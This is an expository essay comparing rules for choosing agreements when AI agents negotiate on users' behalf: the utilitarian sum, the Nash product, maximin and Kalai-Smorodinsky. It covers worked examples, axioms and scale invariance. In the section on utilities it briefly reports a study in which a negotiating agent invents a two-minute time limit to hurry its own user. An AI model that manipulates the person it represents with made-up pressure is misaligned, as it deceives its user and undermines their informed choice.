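# Choosing a rule to combine users' interests when AI agents negotiate for them: utilitarian sum, Nash product or maximin

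## Users, agents and the rule that picks an agreement

AI agents, programs built on large language models that can take actions as well as answer questions, have begun to negotiate for people. They haggle over prices, leases and delivery dates, and in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) they traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each agent acts for one user, the person or organisation that sent it (economists say "principal"). There are usually many agreements that two users would both prefer to no deal, but the users rank those agreements differently. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which founded modern bargaining theory, described two people who can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way".

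Users could reach more than one agreement, so their agents need a rule for choosing among them. Economists and philosophers have three familiar proposals. The utilitarian sum picks the agreement with the largest total of what everyone gets. The Nash product multiplies together each user's gain over having no deal and picks the agreement with the largest result. Maximin picks the agreement that makes the smallest of those gains as large as possible. These rules often lead to different agreements.

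In outline, a user tells an agent what they want, in an interview or a few typed instructions. The agent turns this into numbers, one for each possible outcome, and either reports them to a central procedure or keeps them private and uses them to judge offers. Nash described two routes to a solution in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), and both have a counterpart in how the agreement is then selected. One starts from axioms, general properties that a solution should have, and deduces which agreement follows. A platform that feeds reported numbers into a formula takes a similar approach. The other models the moves that the two sides make as they bargain, so the agreement results from their offers and refusals without anyone computing it.

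The formula uses only what agents report about their users' interests. If an agent has misunderstood its user, or skews the numbers in the user's favour, the formula will optimise the wrong thing.

### Utilities, gains and the feasible set

A utility is a number for how much a user values an outcome. Utilities must also match the user's preferences between gambles: the user prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Ana assigns 4 to one plan, 2 to another and 0 to no deal. She should then be indifferent between the second plan for certain and a coin flip between the first plan and no deal, because both have an expected utility of 2. If she prefers one to the other, the numbers are wrong. Her choices between gambles don't show whether her 4 is more than somebody else's 2, which is an interpersonal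 comparison.

The disagreement point is the set of utilities that the users get if they reach no agreement, and a user's gain is their utility from the agreement minus their utility from no deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of how the user's presence changes what a negotiating agent does, gives an example. An agent tells its user that the proposed deal (two packages of firewood, two of food, one of water) is worth 21 points, against 5 for no deal, so the gain is 16. The same agent also makes up a two-minute time limit to hurry the user, so we can't assume that an agent always serves the person it represents.

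On a graph with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and that of her counterpart, Ben, on the vertical axis, each possible agreement is a point. The feasible set is the set of all these points. It includes lotteries, which are agreements to let chance decide between outcomes at fixed odds. A lottery between two agreements lies on the straight line that joins them. An agreement is Pareto-efficient when no other would help one user without hurting the other. The Pareto-efficient agreements lie along the upper right-hand edge of the feasible set. Both users have reason to want to reach that edge, but any move along it makes one of them worse off.

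### The formulas

The two users' utilities from an agreement are u₁ and u₂. Their utilities at the disagreement point, where there is no deal, are d₁ and d₂. M₁ and M₂ are the most that each user could get from a feasible agreement that leaves the other no worse off than no deal.

| Rule | Agreement it picks |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | the one with the largest u₁ + u₂ |
| Nash product | the one with the largest (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) |
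| Maximin | the one with the largest min(u₁ − d₁, u₂ − d₂) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the Pareto-efficient one where (u₁ − d₁)/(M₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(M₂ − d₂) |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each user the same fraction of the largest gain that user could have had, rather than maximising a total. It is a useful fourth rule to compare because it is an alternative to the Nash product and serves much the same purpose.

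All four rules choose only among agreements that leave nobody below the disagreement point, since a user who would end up below it would walk away. The sum needs this restriction because the largest total can come with a loss for one side. The product needs it because two losses multiply to a positive number. The disagreement point doesn't otherwise affect which agreement the sum picks, because subtracting d₁ and d₂ changes every total by the same amount. It matters a great deal for the product and maximin, because both are calculated from users' gains over the disagreement point.

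With more than two users, the rules use the sum, product or minimum of all users' gains. If several agreements tie under maximin, a refinement called leximin picks the one whose second-smallest gain is largest, then compares the third-smallest if they still tie, and so on.

### Two plans for Ana and Ben

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use a small game to show that the rules can pick different agreements. Two players each choose one of two options, and they get nothing unless they choose the same one. In negotiation terms, plan X gives Ana 4 and Ben 1, plan Y gives each 2, and no deal gives both 0. They may also agree on a lottery between the plans.

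| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 4 | 1 | **5** | 4 | 1 |
| Plan Y | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | **2** |
| Fair coin between X and Y | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | **4.5** | 1.5 |

The sum picks X, maximin picks Y, and the Nash product picks a fair coin flip between them. If p is the probability of X, Ana's expected utility is 2 + 2p and Ben's is 2 − p. Their sum, 4 + p, is highest at p = 1. Ben's expected utility is never higher than Ana's, so maximin maximizes his, which is highest at p = 0. The product, (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p², is highest at p = ½, where it equals 4.5.

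Without lotteries, X and Y tie at a product of 4, so the Nash product does not decide between them. With lotteries, the product peaks at the fair coin, where a small shift in probability gives one user a proportional gain equal to the other's proportional loss. Starting from the fair coin, one more percentage point of probability on X adds 0.02 to Ana's 3 and takes 0.01 from Ben's 1.5, and each change is two-thirds of one percent.

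The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also picks the fair coin, since it gives Ana three quarters of her maximum of 4 and Ben three quarters of his maximum of 2. This agreement between the rules depends on the particular numbers. Stastny and colleagues also mention a more lopsided pair of outcomes, (15, 10) and (1, 11). If no deal is again worth 0 to both users, the Nash product picks (15, 10) with certainty, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks a lottery that gives it a probability of about 91 percent. Maximin lowers that probability to two thirds, where both users expect 10⅓; the user who could have had 15 gives up 4⅔ so that the other can gain ⅓. None of the rules picks (1, 11) with certainty, although it is Pareto-efficient.

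In the two-plan example, Ana does best if the parties adopt the sum and Ben does best if they adopt maximin. Their disagreement about which rule is fair is therefore also a conflict of interest, and arguing about it can amount to repeating the original negotiation.

### Where a rule can sit

The formulas leave open who applies them, and the same formula does a different job depending on the answer.

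A designer can build the rule into a neutral platform that takes reports from both agents and computes an agreement. Platforms differ in how much they ask the agents. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) contrasts two designs. The centre of a combinatorial auction collects every party's full utility information and computes the best allocation in one step, while a mediator questions the agents in rounds until it finds a Pareto-efficient outcome. Such a mediator still needs another rule to choose between efficient outcomes.

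Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a neutral third party with human negotiators. They had 344 participants negotiate the sale of a fictional web domain in pairs. In the treatment group, once a pair had struck a deal, a language model interviewed the buyer and seller separately and in confidence, then proposed a replacement that took effect only if both accepted it. Pairs adopted the replacement 87 percent of the time. The model treated the existing deal as, in effect, the new disagreement point and looked for one that both sides would prefer, without applying any of the formulas above. Its proposals mostly added other terms and rarely changed the price, so the original negotiation had already decided much of how the gains were divided.

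A developer can instead make the rule the goal of each agent. Stastny and colleagues study a case in which separate developers each train an agent to maximise some measure of joint welfare, and the agents meet only after deployment. This works if the developers chose the same measure. If Ana's agent pursues X because it maximises the sum, and Ben's pursues Y because it maximises the smallest gain, both users get nothing. Stastny and colleagues found in simulations that such mismatched agents cooperated much less well. The arrangement is also odd for the user, because if Ben's agent sincerely maximised the sum, it would argue for X, the worse of the two plans for Ben.

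Most people who send an agent to negotiate presumably just want it to get the best terms it can for them. An agent loyal only to its own user maximises that user's utility rather than any of the three quantities, and takes the other side's utility into account only as far as it must to get agreement. (Ana's loyal agent would push for X because X suits Ana, though the sum also picks X.) Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, train models toward roughly this sort of loyalty. They want the agent to withhold information that the other side could exploit and to resist manipulation. They point out that a candid answer about how flexible a buyer is on price may be honest and helpful to the seller but still cost the buyer money. Their reward for bargaining tasks is a score for progress toward the user's own aim, minus half the score for leaked information, with no term for what the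 other side gains.

Developers' instructions to general-purpose models tend to take the same approach, with some limits. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, asks the model to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation "without representing their interests". Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, also want Claude to give some weight to the interests of third parties. These instructions make for a decent negotiator, but they fall far short of a formula for dividing the gains.

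Finally, researchers use the rules to score negotiations in which the agents were pursuing other goals. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) notes that work on automated negotiation often measures fairness against the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) calculates the largest sum and the largest product that a central planner could have achieved by assigning the agreements, and contrasts them with selfish turn-by-turn play. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which has language models bargain over a price, treats the Nash solution as a descriptive baseline and not as a prediction of what the agents will do.

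The rule used to score agents can differ from the goal the agents are given. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran five models through 160 buying and selling tasks. They prompted the seller's agent to maximise profit "while being reasonable" and described the buyer's agent as looking for a good deal. The main score, however, rested largely on a Nash product, calculated as four times the buyer's share of the largest possible joint surplus, times the seller's share. An agent that took the whole surplus would have served its user very well but scored zero on that term. When Liu and colleagues rescored the outcomes by plain product, sum and minimum, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first under all three. Lower down, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct beat InternVL3-38B on the sum (0.35 to 0.29) but trailed it on the product and the minimum, by margins too small to mean much.

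### What the evidence can settle

A theorem can show that only one rule has a given list of properties, or that a user can profit from false reports under a given rule. Survey results cannot overturn such a theorem. But anyone who rejects a property on the list can reject the rule, and a proof cannot establish whether real agents satisfy its assumptions.

Experiments and surveys show what people accept and what they call fair. The 87 percent figure in Yang and Nyarko's experiment is good evidence that both sides preferred the new deal to the old one, but it doesn't show whether a third deal would have divided the benefit better. A survey majority for maximin doesn't make maximin fair either, though a designer who ignores that majority should expect complaints.

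In a simulation, researchers assign the utilities, so they know every feasible deal and can measure how far an agreement falls short of the best one. Liu and colleagues could therefore report that the deals their five models struck left, on average, between 33 and 43 percent of the possible joint surplus unrealised. But these results are only as good as the assigned utilities. When they rescored the same contracts assuming diminishing returns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the Nash product.

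Systems in use have real stakes, and they show which rules designers adopt and whether users learn to game those rules. Their weakness is that researchers can't observe the utilities directly. Anthropic could count the trades in its office market and list the prices, but it knew what the goods were worth to each employee mainly from an interview of under ten minutes. That is weak evidence for judging how close the trades came to maximizing the sum, the product or the minimum of the employees' gains.

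## What the axioms prove about the sum, the product and maximin

Economists often need only four axioms to eliminate every bargaining rule but one. Most of the axioms they use look modest. For example, one requires only that the rule pick a Pareto-efficient agreement.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes two ways to read such a result. Nash offered his axioms as a description of how rational people bargain, so evidence about real negotiations can count against them. (Ariel Rubinstein later derived the same solution from a model in which bargainers alternate offers.) An arbitrator can read the same axioms as instructions, and a platform that computes agreements for AI agents is in the arbitrator's position. Kıbrıs adds that an axiom suited to one application may not suit another.

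The bargaining theorems below let users take less than an agreement offers, so if (4, 1) is feasible then so is (3, 1).

### Nash's four axioms

Nash's theorem uses these axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The rule picks a Pareto-efficient agreement.
- **Symmetry.** If the feasible set looks the same after the two users swap places, both get the same utility. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
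- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying one user's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which agreement the rule picks.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some agreements drop out and the chosen one is still available, the rule still picks it.

The Nash product is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Nash defended the independence axiom by imagining two people who would agree on a fair bargain from a large set of options. They should also be willing to promise in advance not to consider some of the other options, which leaves a smaller set with the same fair bargain.

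The two-plan example shows how the proof works. The product is largest at the fair coin, (3, 1.5). Scale invariance allows us to divide Ana's utilities by 3 and Ben's by 1.5, which turns that point into (1, 1). Plan X becomes (4/3, 2/3) and plan Y becomes its mirror image, (2/3, 4/3). The feasible set is now symmetric, so the two users must get the same utility. The only efficient point with equal utilities is (1, 1), which is the fair coin in the original units.

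Nash needs the independence axiom for feasible sets that don't become symmetric after rescaling, which is most of them. Once rescaling puts the point with the largest product at (1, 1), the whole set lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If a feasible point lay above that line, a lottery that mixed a little of it into (1, 1) would have a product above 1. Nash draws a large square around the set, symmetric between the users, with one side on the line. If the square were the feasible set, efficiency and symmetry would require the rule to pick (1, 1). The actual set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence the rule must pick that point there too.

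In the two-plan example, efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance are enough to require the fair coin flip, so the independence axiom isn't needed. This is why the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule agreed with the Nash product. A small change to the numbers makes the two rules choose differently.

### When a plan improves

Suppose plan X becomes worth 1.4 to Ben instead of 1, and nothing else changes. If p is again the probability of X, Ana expects 2 + 2p and Ben expects 2 − 0.6p. The product of the two increases up to p = 1, where it reaches 5.6, so the Nash product now picks X with certainty. Ben gets 1.4, less than the 1.5 he expected before X became better for him.

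This happens because the Nash product weighs proportional gains against proportional losses, and the better X is for Ben, the less he gives up by moving towards it. The result is awkward for anyone who wants agents to look for better deals, since Ben would have been better off if his agent had not found this one.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule avoids it. Ana's largest possible gain is still 4 and Ben's is still 2, and they get equal fractions of those gains when p = 0.625. Ana then expects 3.25 and Ben 1.625, so both share in the improvement. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom. The theorem needs only a slightly weaker version, restricted monotonicity, which requires that nobody lose when the feasible set grows but each user's largest possible gain stays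 the same. Their rule is the only one that satisfies restricted monotonicity and the three axioms they kept.

The proof, as Kıbrıs presents it, first rescales gains so that each user's largest possible gain is 1. In the original two-plan example, this puts the equal-fractions point at (0.75, 0.75). The proof then uses a smaller feasible set containing only that point, no deal, the two outcomes where one user gets 1 and the other gets nothing, and all lotteries over these outcomes. This set is symmetric, so the rule must pick (0.75, 0.75). The real set contains the smaller one and has the same largest gains, so by monotonicity neither user may get less than 0.75, and no other feasible point gives both of them that much.

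The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule violates independence. Suppose a regulator forbids any lottery that gives X more than an even chance. The fair coin is still allowed, and the Nash product still picks it. But Ana's largest possible gain has dropped from 4 to 3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves to a 2/7 chance of X, where Ana expects about 2.57 and Ben about 1.71. Whether this is a defect depends on whether Ana had a legitimate claim to the gain of 4. If she did, losing it should weaken her position. If it was only an opening demand that nobody would have granted, it is hard to see why removing it should leave her worse off.

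Restricted monotonicity also allows some improvements to leave a user worse off. If Ana's utility from X rises from 4 to 6 in the original example, her largest possible gain increases, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves towards X and Ben drops from 1.5 to about 1.43. Under the Nash product he ends up lower still, at 1.25.

*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) proves that maximin is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, a weak form of efficiency, and independence from where each user's zero of utility is set. Strong monotonicity requires that no user lose when the feasible set grows.

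The proof can be applied to Ana and Ben, starting with a smaller problem in which each can get anything from 0 to 2 whatever the other gets. The only outcome that satisfies symmetry and efficiency is (2, 2). Adding plan X and the lotteries that include it enlarges the feasible set, so under strong monotonicity neither user may get less than 2. Plan Y is the only agreement that gives both of them at least 2, so anyone who accepts strong monotonicity and the milder axioms must choose it. The same argument would hold if X gave Ana 1,000 and Ben 1.99, which is a good reason to hesitate over strong monotonicity.

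Maximin also violates scale invariance, because it compares Ana's gain with Ben's, and that comparison is meaningful only if both are measured in the same units. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* identifies this as the only requirement on its list that maximin fails. Maximin is only weakly efficient because it is indifferent between (2, 2) and (3, 2), where the smallest gain is the same. Leximin chooses (3, 2), but it violates strong monotonicity. If a plan worth (2, 4) is added, leximin picks a lottery that gives each user an expected gain of 2⅔, so Ana's gain falls from 3.

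*Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends the result to games in which smaller groups of players can also strike deals. Given other weak axioms, rules that equalise compensation are again the only monotonic ones.

The sum fails even the restricted version. Let Y be worth (2, 2) as before and X worth (3, 0.5), so the sum selects Y. If X becomes worth 1.5 to Ben, the sum switches to X and Ben falls from 2 to 1.5.

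### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The case for the sum comes from treating the users as a group with its own preferences. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi assumed that each individual and the group rank gambles by expected utility, and that the group respects unanimous preferences. These assumptions imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

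If Ana and Ben are both indifferent between two gambles, the group must be too, so its utility can depend only on their two utilities. The group also ranks gambles by expected utility, so its utility for a coin flip between two outcomes is the average of its utilities for those outcomes. The same is true of Ana's and Ben's utilities. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

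The Nash product ranks the fair coin above both X and Y, but a group that maximised expected utility would never rank a coin flip above both of its outcomes. More generally, *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) concludes that any bargaining rule that imposes symmetry before the lottery is drawn is inconsistent with the expected-utility postulates for the group.

It isn't obvious that the group should obey those postulates. Suppose one indivisible prize is worth 10 to whichever of Ana and Ben gets it and nothing to the other. Under the postulates, a group that cares equally about both must be indifferent between giving the prize to Ana and tossing a coin for it. Most people would say the coin is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that if Ana and Ben care about having had a fair chance, their utilities should already reflect it. This preserves the theorem but makes the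 utilities much harder to elicit, because the value of an outcome then depends on how the parties arrived at it.

Accepting all of Harsanyi's premises doesn't settle the choice between X and Y, because his theorem leaves the weights open. The weighted sum picks X if Ben's utility counts less than twice as much as Ana's, and Y if it counts more than twice as much. At exactly twice, both plans and every lottery between them tie. According to Harsanyi, whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on a value judgment depends on how much is known about the individuals. The plain sum, with equal weights, needs the further claim that one unit of Ana's utility matters as much as one unit of Ben's.

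*Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives relative utilitarianism from axioms. This rule sets the weights by formula, rescaling each user's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. One axiom requires that an agreement chosen when lotteries are unavailable still be among those chosen when lotteries are allowed. The Nash product violates this axiom in the two-plan example, where X and Y tie without lotteries but neither is chosen once lotteries are allowed. Relative utilitarianism satisfies it, but only with a tie. X, Y and every lottery between them score 1.5, so Ana and Ben would still need another way to choose.

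### Shapley's link between the rules

The weights at which everything ties, 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben, also make their weighted gains equal at the fair coin, since 1 × 3 and 2 × 1.5 are both 3. The weighted total is 6, and no feasible agreement has a larger one. The Nash point is therefore both a utilitarian and an egalitarian choice, provided both goals use these weights.

Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, proposed that an outcome is acceptable only if some rescaling of the users' utilities makes it "both equitable and efficient", meaning that it gives equal gains and the largest total. In every two-user bargaining problem of the kind Nash studied, the Nash product picks the point that passes this test. The rescaling multiplies each user's utility by a weight, which is 1 divided by that user's gain at the Nash point. Nash's own proof already used this rescaling,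 which moves the solution to (1, 1), where gains are equal, and leaves no feasible point with a total above 2.

These weights depend on which deals are available, so they don't measure how much Ana's and Ben's interests matter. When X becomes worth 1.4 to Ben and the Nash point moves to (4, 1.4), Ben's weight relative to Ana's rises from 2 to about 2.86, although he hasn't become any needier.

For two users, Shapley's result also implies that the Nash point lies between the unweighted sum's choice and maximin's. In an example from Nash's 1950 paper, Bill and Jack barter belongings that they value differently, including a ball and a knife. The largest possible total gain is 18, and the trade that is best for Jack among those that reach it gives Bill a gain of 14 and Jack a gain of 4. Under the Nash product, Jack also gets the ball, which is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so the gains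 become 12 and 5. Under maximin, Jack also keeps the knife with probability 7/8, and each of them gains 6.75, for a total of 13.5.

Bill and Jack have no money in this example. If they could pay each other, and each valued money at a constant rate in the same units as the goods, they could make the trades that produce a total gain of 18 and share it through payments. Nash's solution and maximin would then both give each of them 9, which would also maximise the sum. Much of the conflict between the rules comes from limits on transferring gains between users.

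How well the Nash product compromises between the utilitarian and egalitarian ideals depends on how one defines a compromise. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* (Rachmilevitch, 2015) proves several versions of its title's claim. Rachmilevitch (2023) used a different midpoint between the two ideals and found that the Nash solution can fall on either side of it. That midpoint changes with the units used to measure what is being divided, so this result should be given little weight.

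Rachmilevitch also showed that with three users, the Nash product may not be a compromise between the sum and maximin. Suppose lotteries are allowed and there are three plans. The first gives 12 to the first user only, the second gives 6 to the second user only, and the third gives 1 to the third user only. The second user's expected benefit is 0 under the sum and 0.8 under maximin, but 2 under the product, which is more than under either of the other rules. A designer who chooses the product as a compromise for two users therefore can't assume that it will be one for a larger group.

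### Harsanyi against Rawls

Harsanyi's further argument for the sum led to a long dispute with the philosopher John Rawls. Both imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member they would be. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that they would use maximin and protect whoever ended up worst off. Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility. They would then choose the principles that give the highest average utility, which for a fixed group is the same as the highest sum.

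Someone who doesn't know whether they will be Ana or Ben expects 2.5 from plan X and 2 from plan Y, so Harsanyi's chooser takes X. Rawls's chooser compares the worst cases, 1 and 2, and takes Y.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He also complained that it discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone fortunate in wealth, health or talent. The lopsided pair of outcomes, (15, 10) and (1, 11), supports the complaint, since maximin there takes far more from one user than it gives the other. Harsanyi's supporters can also question maximin's pessimism. An expected-utility maximiser would choose Y over X only if the chance of being Ana were no more than one in three, and ignorance seems a poor reason to believe that.

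The best reply on Rawls's side is that ignorance is an equally poor reason to believe in even odds. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) sets out four standard criteria for choosing without probabilities. They include maximin and Harsanyi's assumption, which is Laplace's principle of treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any. Decision theory alone is not enough to choose among the four.

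Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi made a technical error, because they were modelling different moral ideals. Harsanyi's equal probabilities express impersonality, because everyone's utility goes into one total regardless of whose it is. Rawls left probabilities out to model autonomy and reciprocity between separate people. This seems right, and it gives Ben a reasonable complaint against X. He will only ever live his own life, and telling him that he might have been Ana doesn't make up for what he loses.

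Users who send an agent to negotiate usually know which side they are on, so the veil doesn't describe their situation. It comes closer when people sign up to a platform before they know what they will be negotiating about. Harsanyi's argument is strongest for a user who expects to be in Ana's position as often as in Ben's, because that user has actual odds of being in either position, and it is much weaker for a user who can foresee being in Ben's every time.

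### Agreeing before or after the facts are known

Roger Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, calls a rule linear if no one's expected utility depends on whether the group chooses before or after learning which options it will have. Myerson proved that an efficient linear rule must be utilitarian, possibly with weights. Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, shows that linearity plays the same role in this theorem as the expected-utility assumption about the group plays in theorems like Harsanyi's.

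Suppose a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide which of Ana and Ben gets 4 from plan X and which gets 1, while Y is worth 2 to each, as before. If they wait for the toss and then apply maximin, they choose Y however the coin lands and get 2 each. If they apply maximin today to their expected utilities, they commit to X whoever it favours, and each expects 2.5. If they maximise the sum instead, they choose X whether they decide before or after the toss, so each expects 2.5 today in both cases.

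Maximin is sensitive to timing here, but both users would rather settle early. Myerson's second theorem concerns rules under which settling early never gives anyone a lower expected utility than waiting. If such a rule is also efficient and satisfies independence, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

The Nash product can make users disagree about when to decide. Suppose a fair coin determines whether both plans will be available tomorrow or only X. If Ana and Ben wait and apply the Nash product tomorrow, they will take X if it is the only plan and toss a coin between the plans if both are available. Their expected utilities are then 3.5 for Ana and 1.25 for Ben. If they apply it today, they commit to Y whenever it is available, and their expected utilities are 3 and 1.5, so Ana prefers to wait and Ben prefers to decide now.

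Planning ahead also creates a problem for people who care about the worst off. In Myerson's own example, maximin ranks a coin toss between (0, 10) and (10, 0) above a certain (4, 4), because each person expects 5 from the toss. Prettenthaler doubts that any true egalitarian would call the result fair, since one person ends up with nothing. He also describes a two-person society that faces a 5 percent risk of disaster. In advance, both the sum and maximin select a plan that gives the two people expected utilities of 525 and 970. If the disaster happens, the plan leaves them with 1,000 and 400. Maximin then selects a transfer that gives each of them 500, while the sum still selects the original plan.

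A platform that uses maximin therefore has to say whether it protects the user with the lowest expected result or the user with the lowest final result, and it has to hold users to lotteries they have lost. A platform that uses the sum doesn't have to make that choice, but it sometimes has to hold users to lost lotteries too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the only available deal is worth 5 to Ana and −1 to Ben, or −1 to Ana and 5 to Ben. Both would sign before the toss, since each expects 2. If either can walk away afterwards, the loser will, so there will never be a deal.

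### The rules compared

The table covers two users. Where several agreements tie for the largest total, the entries for the sum treat all of them as chosen.

| Axiom | Sum | Nash product | Maximin | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | yes | weak form | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | no | yes | no | yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | yes | yes | no |
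| Restricted monotonicity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Strong monotonicity | no | no | yes | no |
| Linearity (timing makes no difference) | yes, if nobody can walk away later | no | no | no |

No rule can satisfy all seven axioms, because only the Nash product satisfies the first four, and it fails the other three. Choosing a rule therefore requires a judgment about which failure is easiest to accept, which can't be derived from the theorems.

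Kıbrıs points out that all these rules also assume that only utilities matter, so two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point get the same solution, however else they differ. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing the proceeds of work that Ben did alone, and their utilities happen to match those of two strangers dividing a windfall. Each rule would treat the two cases identically. Anyone who thinks Ben's work entitles him to more has to account for that separately, perhaps through the disagreement point or through weights.

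## Which rules keep their meaning when utilities are reported numbers

Scale invariance matters a great deal to a platform that works from agents' reports, because under a rule that lacks it, the agreement can depend on which of several equally honest sets of numbers an agent sends.

### Two honest agents, two scales

Ana's agent reports 4 for plan X, 2 for plan Y and 0 for no deal. It could just as truthfully have reported 40, 20 and 0, or 14, 12 and 10. All three lists imply that Ana is indifferent between Y for certain and an even chance of X or no deal. Multiplying her numbers by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which gamble she prefers, so her choices can't show which list is right.

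Temperature scales work in much the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, and neither is the correct scale. Only the ratios between differences are the same on both. Similarly, for Ana, the step from no deal to Y is half the step from no deal to X, whatever scale her agent uses. Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit because both measure the same thing, but Ana's numbers describe her preferences and Ben's describe his, and neither list includes a way to convert between them.

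Two agents that both rate outcomes out of ten may still be using different units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* raises this problem for elections in which voters grade the candidates. Some voters are tougher graders than others, so an A from one voter need not be a stronger endorsement than a B from another. The entry adds that comparisons between people are harder to justify if the numbers measure a feeling that only the person having it can observe than if they measure the possession of some objective good.

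Someone could set the exchange rate by judgment. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, describe a thought experiment that the economist Kenneth Arrow called extended sympathy, in which an observer judges whether it is better to be one person in one situation or another person in another. They also warn that perfectly rational observers can disagree completely about such judgments. A platform that made these judgments would add its own opinion to the reports.

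Researchers who write the payoffs themselves don't face this difficulty. Stastny and colleagues assumed that each player fully knew the other's rewards, and they put the 4 and the 1 in their game on the same scale.

### Changing Ben's numbers

Ben's agent reports 1 for X, 2 for Y and 0 for no deal. It could just as honestly report 4, 8 and 0, because multiplying all three numbers by 4 doesn't change the preferences they describe. X would then be worth (4, 4) and Y would be worth (2, 8). The sum switches from X to Y, because Y now totals 10 and X totals 8. Maximin switches from Y to X, because the smallest gain is now 4 under X and 2 under Y. The Nash product still picks the fair coin, because multiplying Ben's gains by 4 multiplies every product by 4 and doesn't change their order.

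| Ben's numbers multiplied by | Sum | Nash product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | fair coin | Y |
| 2 | tie | fair coin | fair coin |
| 4 | Y | fair coin | X |

As the multiplier goes from 1 to 4, maximin selects every possible lottery between the plans in turn. Whoever chooses Ben's unit can therefore make maximin select any efficient agreement, and make the sum select either plan, without misstating any preference.

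Adding a constant to a user's numbers causes trouble for different rules. Suppose Ben's agent adds 10 to everything and reports 11 for X, 12 for Y and 10 for no deal. If the platform subtracts the 10 before computing gains, nothing changes. If it does not, and treats Ben's no-deal value as 0, the product becomes (2 + 2p)(12 − p), where p is the probability of X. This increases up to p = 1, so the Nash product picks X. Moving from Y to X now appears to lower Ben's utility by only about 8 percent, from 12 to 11, while it doubles Ana's. Maximin also picks X, because Ben's inflated numbers are never the smallest. The sum still picks the same agreement, because every agreement's total rises by 10.

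A much smaller mistake would be enough. If the platform sets Ben's no-deal value too low by an amount s, the product picks X with probability (1 + s)/2, up to a maximum of 1. An error of one unit therefore replaces the fair coin with X, and an error of one unit in the other direction replaces it with Y. The product's invariance depends on how accurate the platform's information is about what happens without a deal.

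### What each rule has to compare

Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) gave economists a general way to state these requirements. Sen asked which changes to people's numbers preserve the information in them, and required a rule to give the same answer after every such change. Roberts's *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006) reviews later work.

The starting point was Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns methods for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow proved that no such method can handle every combination of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and compare any two options using only how people rank those two. Economists call this last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Nash's axiom of the same name. Sen showed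 that the impossibility remains when utilities replace the rankings, if each person's utility scale has its own unit and zero.

This is because a rule that can use only X and Y has just two numbers for Ana, 4 and 2. Rescaling and shifting can turn them into 1 and 0, or into 1,000 and 999. The only information left is that she prefers X, and a rule with only this information about each user has only rankings to work with, as in Arrow's theorem. It takes at least three options to say anything about how strongly a person prefers one to another.

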